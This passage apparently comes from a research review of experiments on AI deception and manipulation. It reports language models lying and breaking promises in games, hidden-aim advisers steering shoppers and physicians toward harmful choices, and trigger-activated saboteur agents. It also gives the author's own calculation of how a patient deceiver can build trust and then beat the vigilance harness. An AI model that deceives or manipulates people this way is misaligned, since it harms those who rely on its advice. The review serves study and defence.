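| Ellawela | Sabotage and deceit | Whom to trust | Repeated games | Early cooperation in 36 to 75 per cent of games |
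| Taraz and colleagues | Staffing a project | The reason for a preference | One negotiation | 107 of 135 agents misled others |

The results conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured how much a well-informed advisee could recover from the messages, while the others counted statements that were false, misleading or not carried out. A model that always adds 12 points scores well on the first measure, because the advisee can subtract the exaggeration, but badly on the second. Subtraction can't correct a false excuse. The advisee also can't correct lies about a choice between two options if the adviser lies half the time, because the message then gives her no information.

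In the number game and the choice game, the models' messages also look like attempts to influence someone who takes them literally. Such a person would invest 52 on hearing "0.52" and pick the losing option on hearing a false report. This can't be the whole explanation, because then the models would lie every time in Taylor and Bergen's game, and none lied much more than half the time.

Repeated play does not reduce deception as consistently as the theory of reputation might suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 largely stopped lying about its order at the restaurant after one round, but GPT-5.2, playing with copies of itself, never did. In a different game, where someone has to volunteer to take a loss for the group, the share of promises GPT-5.2 broke rose over the rounds from 10 per cent to more than a third. The stakes were the same in all ten rounds. None of these experiments gave a model a series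 of small decisions followed by a far more important one without also ordering it to deceive.

Even when its goal stays the same, a model's honesty in one situation does not reliably predict its honesty in another. In the main version of the staffing task, 11 of 20 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol made no misleading statement, but in the version that offered a ready-made excuse, the same model used it in eight runs out of ten. Every agent running on Kimi K3 misled its colleagues in the main version, but that model used the excuse in no more than two runs out of ten. The excuse version had a stricter confidentiality rule, which may explain part of the change in GPT-5.6 Sol but not why Kimi K3 changed in the opposite direction.

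## Experiments with language models as advisees

A language model agent often has to act on what others tell it, such as a tip on a message board or a stranger's proposed change to a program. It can go wrong by trusting an adviser who knows too little or one with different goals. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) distinguishes vigilance about a source's competence from vigilance about its motives.

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared models with a rational standard for learning from people who have something to gain. According to the summary in *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), models can come close to that standard in controlled settings but do worse on realistic material such as online advertisements. Chu and Huang add that the models did better when something drew their attention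 to the speaker's motives.

### Good and bad advice on the same problems

Robinson and colleagues studied how models respond to advice while carrying out a task. They cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents urged one another into unauthorised actions. In their experiment, six recent models each played the agent, with GPT-5 as the adviser.

The agent had one of three jobs. In web navigation, it followed links one at a time to find a safe download of a video game without landing on a page with a virus. In online shopping, it chose among listings for the same kind of item, at least one of which was a scam. In code review, it accepted one of four proposed changes to a program. One fixed a security flaw, and the other three only seemed to fix it or added new flaws. The websites, listings, scams and viruses were all real.

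The adviser received the same information as the agent, along with the right answer. In one condition it was instructed to help the agent, and in the other to steer it away from the best choice or towards the worst. The agent was told only that the messages were suggestions from an outside adviser. In one shopping problem, a 1969 convertible cost about half as much as similar cars. The helpful adviser warned that the price was suspiciously low, while the malicious one called the car a bargain.

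The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the six models.

| Job | Problems | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 4 | 79 | 29 | 83 |
| Code review | 10 | 67 | 41 | 98 |
| Online shopping | 10 | 68 | 22 | 92 |
| Average | | 71 | 31 | 91 |

Malicious advice lowered the success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. Helpful advice had less room to change the rate because the agents already solved 71 per cent of the problems alone.

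Every model did worse with a malicious adviser on every task, so the overall effect is convincing despite the small number of problems. Comparisons between models are much less reliable. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 75 per cent to zero in web navigation, a difference of three problems, and by only one problem in ten in code review.

Robinson and colleagues also conclude that skill at a task is largely separate from vigilance, because success without an adviser hardly predicted success with a malicious one. The correlation was 0.28 across 18 combinations of model and job. With so few combinations, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.66, so skill and vigilance may be more closely related than the researchers conclude.

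### Rating a suggestion and following it anyway

Robinson and colleagues tested whether agents follow bad advice because they can't tell that it is bad. They repeated the experiment and asked each model to rate the suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Harmful suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. All six models rated harmful suggestions below zero on average. Grok 4.5 gave them −0.63, yet a malicious adviser cut its success rate from 67 to 30 per cent.

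Robinson and colleagues infer that the models can judge advice but trust advisers naively. They suggest that training models to satisfy users may have caused this naive trust, though they did not test that explanation.

Their evidence is equally consistent with the models assessing the suggestions only when asked to rate them. The ratings show that the models could have spotted many of the bad suggestions, but not that they had done so when they followed them. Averages can also hide individual mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful suggestions an average rating of only −0.17, so it may have rated some of them as neutral or good.

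Robinson and colleagues warned the agents that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative and told them to follow it only if they believed it was right. The warning raised success against a malicious adviser by 18.1 points on average, but by only 0.8 points in code review. The models had rated harmful code suggestions at −0.32 when asked directly, so the general warning apparently did not prompt them to make that assessment.

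### The vigilance harness

Robinson and colleagues therefore built what they call a vigilance harness, a program that makes the model judge each suggestion separately. It sends the model three queries, each in a separate context. In the first, the model extracts the recommended action from the advice. In the second, it rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments. In the third, it chooses an action as if there were no adviser.

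The harness then updates its trust in the adviser, *λ*, which starts at 0.5. If the suggested action has a rating of *v*, the harness treats (1 + *v*)/2 as the chance of such a suggestion from a helpful adviser and (1 − *v*)/2 as the chance from a malicious one. Bayes' rule gives

posterior = (1 + *v*)*λ* / [(1 + *v*)*λ* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *λ*)].

Trust moves only part of the way towards this posterior:

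new *λ* = *λ* + *α* × |*v*| × (posterior − *λ*).

Here *α* is an update rate, which Robinson and colleagues set to 0.5. The factor |*v*| makes trust change less when the rating is close to zero.

Finally, the harness compares trust in the adviser, *λ*, with *τ*, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone. If the adviser's suggestion differs from the model's own choice, the agent takes the suggestion when *λ* is higher and the model's choice when *τ* is higher.

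| | Success with a malicious adviser | Success with a helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Warning | 49 per cent | 76 per cent |
| Harness | 67 per cent | 74 per cent |

The harness raised agents' success rate by 36.4 percentage points when the adviser was malicious and lowered it by 17.2 when the adviser was helpful. Agents without any adviser solved 71 per cent of the problems. A helpful adviser raised that by 20 points for unprotected agents but by only about 3 for agents with the harness. The harness therefore removed most of the benefit of good advice, although Robinson and colleagues say it largely kept that benefit.

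In effect, the harness mostly made the agents ignore their advisers. On these averages, agents with the harness do better than both unprotected agents and agents with no adviser only if between about 32 and 39 per cent of advisers are malicious. Below that range, unprotected agents do better than those with the harness, and above it, agents with no adviser do.

In shopping and code review, the agent makes a single decision, so the harness can update trust only once. Starting from 0.5, trust becomes 0.5 + *v*²/4 after a positive rating and 0.5 − *v*²/4 after a negative one, so it stays between 0.25 and 0.75. If *τ* is 0.7, the agent overrides its own choice only for a suggestion it rates above 0.89.

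Robinson and colleagues also tried other values of *τ*. These are the averages for the two single-decision jobs:

| Value of *τ* | What the agent does | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Always follows the adviser | 0 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 0.5 | Follows any suggestion it rates above zero | 57 per cent | 97 per cent |
| Model's measured success rate | Follows only very highly rated suggestions | 65 per cent | 78 per cent |
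| 0.8 | Never follows the adviser | 67 per cent | 69 per cent |
| No harness | | 31 per cent | 95 per cent |

They recommend setting *τ* to the model's measured success rate, but for these two jobs 0.5 looks better over a wide range of conditions. It gives the agent nearly the full benefit of good advice and still almost doubles its success against a malicious adviser. At that setting, the rule amounts to asking the model what it thinks of a suggestion and acting on the answer.

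That rule did badly in web navigation, where agents using it solved only a third of the problems even with a helpful adviser. Models rated helpful suggestions there at 0.05 on average, perhaps because every page looked dangerous. The harness also did worse than the simple warning in an additional test with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, because the models were less accurate at recognising harmful moves.

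### An adviser that earns trust first

Each adviser in this experiment was either helpful or malicious throughout. The following test of the harness against a patient deceiver is our own calculation from the published equations.

Suppose trust starts at 0.5, the update rate is 0.5 and *τ* is 0.7. The adviser first makes two good suggestions that the agent rates at 0.8. After the first, the posterior is 0.9, and trust rises to

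0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.66.

After the second, it rises to 0.77. The adviser then makes a harmful suggestion, and the agent correctly gives it a rating of −0.5. The posterior is 0.53, so trust falls only to

0.77 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.53 − 0.77) = 0.71.

This is still above 0.7, so the agent follows the harmful suggestion instead of its own choice. A rating of −0.5 is slightly worse than the average that models gave to harmful suggestions in the experiment.

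More good suggestions make the problem worse:

| Good suggestions first | Trust before the harmful one | Worst rating at which the agent still follows it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | −0.54 |
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 0.94 | −0.90 |
| 10 | 0.99 | −0.99 |

After ten good suggestions, the agent follows almost anything, including an action it considers close to the worst possible. The harness reproduces the fault it was designed to correct, because it lets the adviser's record override the judgement it elicits from the model. Unlike Dworczak and Smolin's trust region, it also doesn't cap the adviser's influence.

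A simple fix would be to reject any suggestion the agent rates below zero, whatever the adviser's record. This would stop the attack above, but it would also reject some good advice whose merits the agent cannot see. Harmful suggestions that look good would still get through, and they would even increase trust in the adviser, because the harness gets no feedback on how its decisions turned out. A deceiver can do the most harm where the agent's own ratings are least reliable, which is also where the agent most needs advice.

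### Making trust fall faster than it rises

Another remedy is to give bad behaviour more weight than good. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to teams of language models that write software together. Some members behave normally until a trigger appears, then send harmful instructions or code.

In their system, a small model screens every message. If a message looks doubtful, a jury of other agents votes on whether to block it, and the votes of trusted and confident jurors count for more. The verdict changes the sender's beta reputation score. A safe message adds 1 to the good count, while an unsafe one adds a much larger penalty to the bad count. Both amounts can be larger in critical tasks. When the score falls below 0.3, the system replaces the agent with a fresh copy that has none of its memories.

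DynaTrust blocked 92 per cent of attacks on average, compared with 49 per cent for an earlier defence called AgentShield. A stricter policy that isolated an agent after its first failed check blocked 95 per cent, but it also flagged 15 per cent of harmless tasks as malicious. That policy reduced the team's success rate on ordinary work from 85 to 67 per cent, while DynaTrust left it at 85.

That tolerance partly protects an agent that mixes harmful messages with useful work. In one run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, such an agent's score dropped after attacks at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered each time. The system removed the agent only at turn 69.

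One betrayal is not always decisive, even when the penalty is large. Suppose an agent starts with a good count of 1 and a bad count of 0, then sends 98 safe messages. If the penalty is 10, its score drops below 0.3 only after 24 unsafe messages. With a penalty of 100, it takes three. A high score does not guarantee that an attack succeeds, because the system may still block each unsafe message individually.

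The system works only if it recognises harmful messages. The attacks followed patterns from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse them. A wrong recommendation with a plausible reason is probably harder to recognise than these attacks, and if the jury passes it, the adviser's score goes up.

### When models stop checking a partner

Language models can also build trust without a program that keeps score. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how often a model pays to check a teammate's work. Four agents play a series of escape games. Each knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team needs all four answers to escape. An agent can spend a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it. It can also volunteer a complete password, which frees everyone if right and kills the volunteer if wrong. If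 nobody volunteers, a random agent dies.

Three of the agents were copies of the model under test, and the fourth was a program whose mistakes Chen controlled. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games, which separates trust from ordinary caution.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with a partner that was always right |
|---|---|---|
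| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 |

Checking less was sensible in this game. GPT-5.1 checked the least with a reliable partner and earned the most in every version. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking and earned the least, and 99 per cent of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered.

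Checking less also makes it easier for a deceptive partner to earn trust with good advice and then exploit it. In one version, the partner was right for three games, wrong for two and right again afterwards. Opus then averaged 2.5 checks per game and Sonnet 2.9. Both checked more than they did with a partner that was always right, but even after the two failures they checked only about half as often as the same models without memory.

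The timing of the partner's failures affected how often the models checked its work. When the partner failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the partner's puzzle. When the partner failed in the first and fifth games instead, Sonnet aimed 24 per cent there, about the share expected if it checked all four puzzles equally. Opus showed a smaller difference in the same direction. An adviser that spreads out its betrayals may therefore attract less attention than one that commits them together.

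A good early record led some models to check a partner less after it failed, and others to check it more. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39 per cent of its checks at a partner that had failed after three good games, and 55 per cent at one that had failed at the start. GPT-5.1 aimed 92 per cent of its checks at the partner that had failed after three good games, and 82 per cent at the one that had failed at the start.

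Chen did only ten runs of each version with failures and five of the version without, so the evidence for differences between models is tentative. The partner sent no persuasive messages and had no hostile aim, and the agents had to infer its errors from conflicting answers or a volunteer's death. The experiment therefore measures trust in a partner's reliability, and models might react differently to evidence that a partner meant to harm them.

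### One misleading tip or many

A deceiver may be more effective by repeating itself than by building a good record. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated 150 navigators crossing a simplified New York City and 100 adversaries trying to send them past billboards. All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model. The navigators did not know which of the agents they met were adversaries.

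Sinha and colleagues sorted 1,500 journeys by what had happened during each one. Among navigators whom adversaries steered repeatedly, 94 per cent passed a billboard at some point, compared with 62 per cent where the main tactic was misleading advice that sounded helpful.

These figures exaggerate the adversaries' influence, because 50 per cent of navigators who met no adversary also passed a billboard. Compared with that group, misleading tips were associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points, and repeated steering with an increase of about 44. Even the 44-point figure may be too high, because a navigator that is already lost travels for longer, so it meets more adversaries and has more chances to pass a billboard by accident. Sinha and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic and do not claim to show what caused the failures.

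Of the navigators that initially refused a bad suggestion, 85 per cent still passed a billboard later. The navigators refused more than 90 per cent of individual suggestions to visit a billboard, but many heard such suggestions repeatedly. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of refusing each suggestion, and each decision is independent, it has about an even chance of accepting at least one out of seven. One navigator met adversaries 39 times and followed only six of their suggestions, but it ended up wandering around Manhattan instead of reaching a university in Queens.

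The navigators' instructions may have made them easier to mislead. After meeting an adversary, a navigator was prompted to think about its next stop while "incorporating the ideas of the person you interacted with", which gave it less freedom to dismiss the adversary's advice.

Sinha and colleagues also retrained both sides ten times on examples of good and bad behaviour. The share of navigators reaching their destination rose from 46 to 57 per cent by the final round. The share passing a billboard was lowest in the eighth round, at 71 per cent. The safest version was therefore not the most successful one, and both remained easy to divert.

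### Identifying a saboteur without benefiting from it

An agent that knows whom to distrust may still not know how to respond. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language models negotiate 20 projects in a row. Each project involved five issues, such as budget and location, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One member had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail and had to disguise it with plausible objections. Every project had at least one deal that all four honest members could accept, so they never needed the saboteur's vote.

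After each negotiation, the agents scored how much they trusted each of the others, and only these scores carried over to the next negotiation. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of producing the scores: a beta reputation score, a fixed list of criteria and the model's own judgement. In the main setting, the saboteur had the lowest score in at least 82 per cent of assessments by the fifth negotiation with all three methods.

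Knowing this did not help them reach more deals. The table shows how often Grok-4.1-Fast reached agreement, with ranges covering the three scoring methods. A hard bargainer is an honest member that holds out for a better deal.

| | One hard bargainer | Two hard bargainers |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5 per cent | 41.5 per cent |
| Scores without guidance | 35.5 to 45 per cent | 41 to 46.5 per cent |
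| Scores with guidance on using them | 58 to 68.5 per cent | 50.5 to 53.5 per cent |
| Random scores with the same guidance | 55.5 per cent | 46.5 per cent |

Sarker and colleagues gave guided agents the scores that unguided agents had formed, so that more accurate scores could not explain any benefit from guidance. With one hard bargainer, agreement still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, so without guidance the agents had left useful information unused.

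Even without guidance, agents made some use of the scores, accepting proposals more often from members they trusted than from those they distrusted. But hard bargainers kept rejecting acceptable offers from honest members in the hope of something better, and one such rejection was enough to block a deal that the saboteur also opposed. Some agents expected the saboteur to reject a deal, wrongly concluded that it would fail however they voted, and so voted against it.

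The benefits of guidance depended on the model. Gemini-2.5-Flash often identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok but gained less from the guidance. With two hard bargainers, no version of the trust scores significantly changed how often Gemini reached agreement. Sarker and colleagues concentrated on Gemini and Grok because some of the other models agreed almost every time anyway, and the rest often accepted deals worse than no deal.

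This saboteur was also easier to identify than a patient deceiver would be, because it tried to block every deal and each attempt gave the others new evidence.

### Responding to evidence by the right amount

Chu and Huang found a similar gap between evidence and action in their 324 scenarios, where partners were fallible but not necessarily hostile. Averaged across task types, the seven models made 81 to 99 per cent of decisions correctly, but they made all three decisions in a scenario correctly 57 to 97 per cent of the time.

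Chu and Huang used 36 pairs of cases that differed only in the partner's record or in how its results came about. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice between the two cases exactly when it should have, but it made the best choice in both cases in only 86 per cent of pairs. In one pair, a partner's success justified keeping a basic contract, and a failure justified a contract that paid for performance. Sonnet chose the performance contract after the success and a more expensive guarantee after the failure. It was right to choose more protection after the failure, but it bought too much in both cases.

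Some models also failed to learn about a partner by working with it. In 15 scenarios, the best first move had a slightly higher immediate cost but revealed how reliable the partner was. In one of them, an agent could follow one adviser's route or reserve two advisers' routes. Reserving both had a slightly lower cost at first, but afterwards the agent knew only whether at least one route had worked. Following a single adviser showed whether that adviser was right and lowered the total expected cost over three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68.

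GPT-5.6 Sol made the more informative move in all 15 scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 5 made it in only one. Seven of these scenarios had a matching version in which the agent could buy the information as an explicit audit. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven, but took the immediate saving in all seven original versions.

Giving the models exact probabilities did not reliably solve the problem either. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang told the models how likely each possible state of the partner was, so the models did not have to infer it. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones.

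## Experiments with people advised by AI

Several research teams have compared people advised by a misleading AI with people advised by an honest one. Most of these trials found large effects on what people believed or chose. The main exception is an eight-week field experiment on political opinion.

### False explanations

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested an adviser that was wrong about half the time. Their 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), and could revise each rating after seeing feedback from an AI system. Of these participants, 289 saw only a verdict of true or false. The other 300 also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

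A wrong verdict from the AI raised people's belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a false explanation raised it by another 0.32. Adding an explanation to a wrong verdict also made people doubt true headlines more.

Participants changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive. Honest explanations may also have had less room to change ratings, since someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point but down by three.

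People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false explanation. People believed a false headline 0.35 points less when the verdict on it didn't follow from the explanation.

An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also tested trivia questions. One of its examples of a deceptive explanation is that an aircraft's black box is bright orange. Flight recorders really are orange, so the experimenters had the true and false explanations reversed. The main results don't depend on this item.

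In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. The models could substantially change belief in either direction, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than those that argued against them.

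A later correction reversed the effect. Instructing the model to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, but whoever runs the model decides whether to include that instruction, and a company that wanted to mislead its users would leave it out.

### Steering a purchase or a diagnosis

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied choices instead of beliefs. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three advisers, all running on GPT-4o. Each participant considered three hypothetical problems, which were either purchases (such as a fitness tracker) or emotional difficulties (such as a quarrel with a close friend). For each problem, participants rated one good option and three harmful ones, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

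The neutral adviser had instructions to help. The second adviser had a hidden aim. Its prompt awarded 100 points if the participant ended up favouring one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third adviser had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. All three had information about the participant's personality traits.

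The table shows the percentage of cases in which people switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

| Adviser | Purchases: to harmful | Purchases: to best | Emotional: to harmful | Emotional: to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3 | 31.7 | 12.8 | 28.2 |
| Hidden aim | 61.4 | 5.3 | 42.3 | 11.7 |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6 | 4.4 | 41.5 | 13.0 |

For purchases, the paper's abstract gives 62.3 per cent for the adviser with a hidden aim and 35.8 per cent for the neutral adviser. Those figures would reduce the difference from 33.1 points to 26.5, which is still large. *PNAS* published a later version in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), that version reports that the hidden aim raised the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight times.

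Giving GPT-4o a list of tactics as well as a hidden aim added little, and it apparently needed no instruction in how to mislead. The list did make the ulterior motive easier to notice. In the purchase problems, 29 per cent of people whose adviser had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13 per cent of those whose adviser had only the hidden aim. Still, 79 per cent of the first group and 87 per cent of the second called their adviser helpful.

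Participants could have caught some of the bad advice, because the screen showed descriptions of all four options. One harmful product in each purchase problem was a likely scam, available only by pre-order from the supplier's own website and with few or no reviews. But participants didn't stand to lose any money, so they had less reason to read carefully than real buyers would. They also answered as an imaginary customer, using that customer's needs and budget instead of their own.

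*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice on doctors making decisions in their own field, where they should be harder to mislead. The study gave 225 physicians from 42 countries anonymised cases from neurocritical care. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer them towards the correct options and the other to steer them towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

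| | Aligned AI | Adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Correct decisions | 83 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering.

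The experiment compared a helpful AI with a hostile one, so part of the fall from 83 to 25 per cent may be due to the loss of good advice. That loss is a weaker explanation for the harmful decisions, because experts would presumably not judge half the decisions of physicians working alone to be harmful. The experiment also left out most of what normally interrupts a mistake in a hospital, such as a colleague who disagrees or a patient who gets worse.

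An adviser can have this much influence without saying anything false. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Two methods were defensible at each of four points in the analysis. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists did not know about the coin flip.

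Participants chose the agent's method 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most later remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. But 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

Both methods were defensible, so an expert with no strong preference might reasonably accept the agent's argument for either. The danger comes when several such choices add up. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. An adviser who wanted a particular conclusion could get it by arguing honestly at each step for the method that favoured it, and a reviewer checking the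 steps one by one would find nothing wrong.

### Exposing the tactics as they happen

Software might alert people to steering they would otherwise miss. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built DISARM, a chat interface designed to do this. After the adviser's third reply, it warns the user that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tags every reply that contains a manipulative tactic. When the user clicks on a tagged reply, DISARM highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic and states the hidden aim it may serve.

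In one test, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and secretly tried to persuade them of something harmful, for example by nudging them towards high-risk investments. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought a related statement was.

The 250 people with an ordinary chat window moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim. The 238 with DISARM moved 3.3 points, 78 per cent less. They rated the chatbot's good intentions at an average of 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 in the other group.

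Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and aim to use, and the DISARM interface read that plan, an advantage no real product would have. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, which is all an outsider would normally see. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model given the same task scored no more than 0.11 against their labels. The experiment therefore shows how much a perfect detector could help, but the team was unable to build one.

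Every participant also had a manipulative adviser, so a warning that made people reject all advice would have looked just as successful. In Robinson and colleagues' experiments with language models, a warning protected the models from malicious advisers but also made them benefit less from helpful ones. A fair test of DISARM would need an honest chatbot and some false alarms.

Participants with DISARM still went along with the chatbot for much of the conversation. About 40 per cent of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives. When they did resist, they mostly disputed what it had said or asked it to be more specific.

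Less specific warnings have been less effective. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes a *Science Advances* study of more than 2,500 people in which writing software suggested words that favoured one side of an issue. Participants' views moved towards that side. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented the shift.

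Labels saying who wrote a message have also failed to help. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI or a human expert, even though most participants believed the label. The label did not show whether the author had a reason to mislead them, whereas DISARM identified the aim and the sentence that served it.

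### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly influence people during ordinary use. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the service, and their trust in it rose slightly.

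For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot instructed to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of those with the unmodified chatbot had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, while the rest discussed an unrelated topic.

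Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would have moved support by about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on such a vote could have been zero.

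The covert chatbot seldom argued its position because basic income rarely came up. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, but the topic came up in an average of only 3.0 conversations for those whose chatbot argued for basic income and 1.8 for those whose chatbot argued against it. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 per cent still never saw a covert argument.

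That cannot be the whole explanation. Even if the entire effect came from the 60 per cent who encountered an argument, it would average only 0.034/0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations among them, about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also brief, since the chatbot was supposed to mention basic income only in passing and at most once per session.

A smaller trial in the third week suggests that attention to the topic accounted for much of the difference. Participants were paid to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it either favourably or even-handedly.

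| What participants did | What the chatbot did | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Used it as they liked for eight weeks | Slipped in arguments about basic income | 0.034 |
| Discussed social media when asked to | Presented social media favourably | 0.168 |
| Discussed basic income when asked to | Argued openly | 0.36 |

Three weeks later, the effect on views of social media was still 0.101. The effect of the open conversation may also have faded, but the researchers measured it only right after the conversation.

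Open persuasion by AI can change behaviour as well as stated opinions. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. People who only consult an AI may not change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) had participants discuss a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody, and neither adviser had a hidden aim. Participants found the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups.

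### Changing an opinion and steering a choice

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. Both arguments are about public opinion and are much weaker when someone asks an AI what to buy or how to treat a patient.

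The most obvious difference is who brings up the subject. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to wait for a chance to raise it, and often never got one. Someone who asks which fitness tracker to buy has already raised the subject and will probably read the whole answer.

People may also have held a view on a political question for years, and over eight weeks they will hear about it from friends and the news. A physician with an unfamiliar case and an AI adviser has fewer other sources of information, and the adviser can influence how she interprets them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An advisee who can't check the facts may be unable to tell the two apart.

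A small change in belief can also reverse a decision. Suppose a patient will have an operation if she thinks it has at least a 50 per cent chance of helping, and she currently puts that chance at 60 per cent. If an adviser lowers her estimate by 15 points, the average shift in Smith and colleagues' unprotected group, she will decide against the operation. She may not get another chance to decide, whereas a voter whose opinion shifted by the same amount could still be persuaded back before the next election.

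The choice experiments probably overstate the danger in one respect, because participants had little or nothing at stake and the adviser tried to mislead them from the start. They may understate it in another, because Sabour and colleagues' participants had no earlier record of good advice from the adviser to reassure them. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot behave honestly for four weeks to earn trust, but then tested it on opinions. An experiment that followed a similarly long honest period with a single harmful recommendation on a real purchase would come much closer to the patient deceiver described in the theory.

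### One adviser or two in debate

An advisee could hear from a second adviser who argues the other side, instead of trying to detect whether the first is dishonest. In theory, advisers with opposite biases can correct each other. Researchers who study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do call this arrangement debate. They have compared it with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer that may be right or wrong.

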